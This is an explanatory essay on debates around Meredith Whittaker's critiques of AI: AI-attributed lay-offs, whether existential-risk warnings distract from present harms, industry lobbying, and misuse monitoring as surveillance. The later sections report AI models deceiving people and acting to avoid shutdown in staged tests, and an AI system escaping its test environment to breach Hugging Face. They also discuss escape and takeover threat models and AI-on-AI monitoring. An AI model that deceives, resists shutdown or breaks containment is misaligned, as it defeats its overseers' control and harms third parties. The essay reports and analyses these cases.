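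Even a company's stated reason for lay-offs is not always clear. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) includes Amazon's 16,000 job cuts in a list of lay-offs and says employers attributed almost all of them to AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, says Amazon attributed the cuts to reducing bureaucracy.

The monthly figures also vary widely. Job cuts blamed on AI were more than sixteen times higher in November 2026 than in October, but a few large announcements can produce such a rise without a comparable change in what AI can do. Still, some recent plans go beyond a vague reference to AI. Procter & Gamble intends to use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the figures, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)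 that consumer goods makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans for how they work.

Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks there is both "some AI washing" and "some real displacement". He sells AI, so his admission that customers exaggerate its effects carries some weight.

### Why both can be true

Whittaker told her audience in 2023 that the replacement of workers "has not been borne out". This was a fair description at the time, when GPT-4 could reliably complete only software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. The evaluation organisation METR has since tracked the task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which models fail half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows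 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update that November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that models were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

METR's tasks are largely software tasks with answers a computer can check, and most jobs are messier. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

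People still have to choose the work and check it, as Whittaker said. But if one person can check what five used to write, the employer can replace four of them. Her statement no longer accurately describes what AI can do. It is still right about mass unemployment, which has not happened, but it is doubtful for young people looking for their first job in an occupation exposed to AI.

An employer can also do both. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people to work remotely in what he called an "Uber type of setup". The assistant still answered most customers, so it had replaced workers, but some of the work returned to people on looser employment terms.

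Fear can have a similar effect without any automation. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that talk of AI as an unstoppable destroyer of jobs benefits companies that profit from "fear-induced low wages". Someone who expects to be replaced next year is less likely to ask for a raise, whether or not the software works. This is plausible, but the Danish pay figures show no sign of it through the end of 2024.

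Researchers would need to follow the work after a lay-off to tell the two explanations apart. If AI has replaced people, the company should have been using it for their tasks before or soon after they left, and should be producing as much as before with fewer paid hours, including hours worked by contractors and overseas suppliers. If AI was a pretext, the same tasks should reappear under other job titles, for lower pay or done by self-employed people, or the company should be doing less. Comparing the company with similar ones that did not adopt AI would help to rule out a general slump.

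Some of this information exists, but in separate places. Payroll firms know who left and what they earned, AI companies know which tasks their customers automate, and freelance platforms know what they pay. Matching these records is difficult even without privacy concerns. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, reports that firms adopting business AI tools increased employment by 10% over two years, but this doesn't settle the question, because growing firms may simply buy more software. New York State has tried a more direct approach since March 2025, by asking employers that give notice of mass lay-offs whether automation was a reason. An employer that attributes lay-offs to AI when speaking to investors but doesn't report automation to the state has given conflicting accounts.

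## Whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms

In 2023 Whittaker argued that AI companies benefit from the fear that their technology could end humanity. She made the argument mainly in May and June, when prominent people were warning that it might almost every week. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google at the start of May so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

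Whittaker responded to Hinton in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She made her case at greater length on a Slate podcast, *Who's Afraid of A.I.?* (2023), first broadcast on 12 May. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes long passages from Slate's printed version. In June she returned to the subject at the re:publica festival in Berlin and in interviews with the Guardian, Context and the Indian news site The Wire. She told the Guardian that the people signing these warnings could pause AI themselves if they wanted to.

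Governments had taken up the warnings about existential risk by the time Whittaker spoke in Lisbon, though reports of her talk do not mention the subject. The UK held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, less than two weeks earlier. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to dealing with problems such as bias and misinformation.

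Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute attended both days of the summit. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told ministers and company executives that a handful of firms were gaining still more control over the economy. She said she was one of "woefully few" people there from civil society. The companies had just agreed to let outsiders test their models before release, and Kak said this agreement would be fragile until legislators made it binding. She also asked what would happen to the systems already on the market, and whose safety the summit was meant to protect.

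### Four empirical claims and a moral one

Whittaker told The Wire that companies had "no scientific evidence" for saying that AI could end human life. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that* (Meyer, 2023) quotes her as saying in Berlin that nothing shows AI is "on the brink of malevolent superintelligence or ever will be". She also thought the warnings were a form of hype, because a product that might destroy the world sounds extremely powerful.

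Her other two empirical claims concern politics. She said that people giving the warnings were asking regulators to act "based on a fantasy not reality", and called this a classic way for businesses to co-opt regulation once they see it coming. She also said the warnings drew attention away from monopolies, surveillance and the treatment of workers. She objected to the warnings' effect, and did not accuse everyone who feared extinction of being disingenuous.

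The moral claim was a response to Hinton, who had said on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to withdraw a paper on AI's harms. Whittaker told Fast Company that she heard Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me." In the Slate interview, she said that waiting for a threat to "the most privileged person in the entire world" implied that threats to low-paid workers, disabled people and others did not matter until then.

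This is a good answer to Hinton's remark but a weaker one to the case for worrying about extinction. Extinction would kill low-paid workers too, and people can fear it on their behalf. Her criticism of whose warnings get heard is harder to dismiss, since Gebru and others had taken risks to raise concerns years before Hinton did. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly complains that wealthy countries' fears about the future can leave them ignorant of suffering elsewhere today.

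### Replies to the distraction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument as two claims. The first is that talk of existential risk increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for it. The second is that these effects take attention from the harm AI does now. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

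Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT explains the rise better than fear does. Executives already had influence over policy, and those in tobacco and energy used theirs to play dangers down. Frightening the public would also be a risky strategy for an AI company, because it could bring stricter rules sooner. Even if all four effects were real, people could still pay more attention to both present and existential harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might work on cleaning training data, which might do little against an existential threat.

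Large companies can use the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg of Meta said in November 2023 that "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" should not crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta was releasing powerful open-weight models at the time and had good reason to play down the dangers of future ones. Neither Clegg nor the companies that warn of extinction are wrong just because their claims serve their interests.

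Many of the people giving these warnings also want to restrain the companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on training large models there and at OpenAI. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his resignation note, in which he wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade: "This is not a marketing stunt." Duncan is wary of the community that many such warnings come from, because of its history of abusive experiments and sympathy for autocracy. Coxon's note is good evidence that the fear is sincere, though the fear could still be mistaken.

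In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity. But he thinks the fear may help the movement against large technology companies, which is the opposite of what Whittaker expected.

The two sides also share a concern about concentrated power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 AI experts to choose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Of the 24 kinds, power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and just ahead of dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the extinction statement, has called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk*. Carlini, in *Machines of ruthless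 efficiency*, argues that the two groups should work together because fear of "AI Doom" mostly takes concerns about present AI one step further.

### An experiment with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that finds people to take paid surveys, and balanced the samples for political ideology and gender.

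One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

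The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This gives some support to Whittaker's claim about hype, although people who think a product is dangerous may not want to buy it. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of *immediate* harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

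| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In the second study, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce this difference. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

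The experiment shows that a few headlines about extinction do not stop people caring about bias or misinformation. It could not show what happens when a newspaper runs a story about extinction instead of one about facial recognition, because the researchers chose what everyone read. It also measured opinions straight after reading, whereas Whittaker was mainly worried about regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

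### Legislators' time and funders' money

The evidence on institutions is less complete. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for both sets of measures. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee accepted much of the distraction argument. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

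In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians still attend to present harms. But legislators, lobbyists and journalists had spent months on the vetoed bill, and might otherwise have spent some of that time on other AI laws.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and there is no way to know what they would have given without the alarm about extinction.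 Funders concerned with catastrophic risk had also gained direct access to politicians. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in this field, helped pay for AI advisers in congressional offices.

The UK provides better evidence for Whittaker's argument. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the government set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Security threats such as cyberattacks and fraud are present harms too, so this was not simply a shift from present harms to future ones. Still, a public body that grew out of concern about extreme risks had set aside one of the harms that Whittaker and Kak wanted governments to address.

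### What AI systems did in 2026

Whittaker's claim that the danger is a fantasy has become harder to defend since 2023. In staged tests, models have deceived people and acted to avoid shutdown. In 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, expects more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such systems. Butterick (2026), who represents authors and artists in lawsuits against AI companies, also dislikes science-fiction scenarios. But in *Big AI to humanity* he finds it plausible that AI systems could hack their way out of confinement, and thinks the risk of catastrophe from badly aligned systems is growing.

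These systems were not superintelligent, and nothing suggests that they were conscious or malevolent. But the usual argument for existential risk requires neither consciousness nor malice. Swoboda and colleagues explain that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, that almost any goal gives the system a reason to keep running and acquire resources, and that a sufficiently capable system could defeat attempts to stop it.

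The Hugging Face breach supports the early part of this argument, because the system did something serious that nobody wanted. It does not show that an AI system could permanently escape human control. In 2023 Whittaker said that "we can still unplug the servers", and that remains true in a test. Shutting a system down would be much harder if it had copied itself to computers its developer did not own, or if hospitals and banks had come to depend on it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could manipulate people into leaving it running, but this assumes that such a system is possible, which is in dispute.

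Her statement that companies had no scientific evidence was therefore more defensible in 2023 than it is now. Even then, a lack of evidence was not enough reason to ignore the question. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in Nature that dismissed talk of an "AI doomsday", and its title suggests that the larger the possible harm, the less evidence should be needed to justify investigating it.

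The breach also makes it harder to separate present harms from existential risk, because an attack on a website is a present harm but can also be a warning about what more capable systems might do. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that flawed systems with modest intelligence are more likely than superintelligent ones to cause mass deaths, for example if a government connected one to nuclear weapons. It concludes that work on present problems can also reduce longer-term risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly describes how existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity.

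### Who wanted binding rules

If companies warned of extinction to obtain rules that suited them, they would presumably have supported the rules that followed. OpenAI's record is mixed. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked US senators for an agency to license the most capable models, but the company had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

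The bill that Newsom vetoed would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Hinton supported it, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom objected that the bill ignored smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, endorsed by Anthropic, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

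Companies and their investors have also paid for political campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a group with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had made an argument much like Whittaker's. Meyer quotes his warning in June 2023 that regulation based on fear of extinction could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors". But Whittaker wanted more regulation of large companies, whereas Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. He was also on Meta's board, as Masnick and Bode of the technology site Techdirt point out, so he was not an outsider defending start-ups. The Californian rules don't fit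 his description of a cartel well, because they apply only to the largest developers.

OpenAI's conduct fits Whittaker's account of how companies co-opt regulation, since it supported licensing in principle but opposed stricter rules when they came closer to becoming law. Anthropic's conduct fits less well because it backed binding rules that most of its rivals resisted, though such rules may also benefit a company with a reputation for caution. Academics and campaigners, who had no products to protect, supported the same rules.

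These laws still do not restrict the surveillance business model. A developer can publish a safety plan and report every serious incident while collecting as much personal data as before. Whittaker told The Wire that she wanted a European ban on surveillance and laws to separate or break up the large technology companies.

### Safety monitoring as surveillance

Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's founder, has gone further and argued that efforts to make AI safe are themselves creating surveillance. He made the argument in *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen published by Conversations with Tyler on 25 November 2026. According to Constantin, Marlinspike said that AI companies look for misuse by scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst cases to human reviewers. He called this "a machinery of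 mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any before it.

Marlinspike would rather have companies train narrow models, each able to recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to monitor the general ones. Cowen brought up the Hugging Face breach and asked whether using AI to watch AI really counted. Marlinspike said it did.

His proposal suits incidents like that breach, in which the AI system did something its developer did not want. It would do less about a person who asks an obedient model for help with a biological weapon, because the problem then is the request. A company would also have to examine a model's conversations to see how it behaves in use, and those contain whatever users have told it. Automatic checks on the user's device could avoid sending the conversations to the company, but someone determined to misuse the model might be able to turn the checks off.

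Marlinspike also has a commercial interest, since his chatbot Confer competes with companies that monitor their users. But if a company reads private conversations to prevent a catastrophe, its users lose some privacy now. This form of Whittaker's concern does not depend on whether extinction is a realistic danger or whether the public is distracted.
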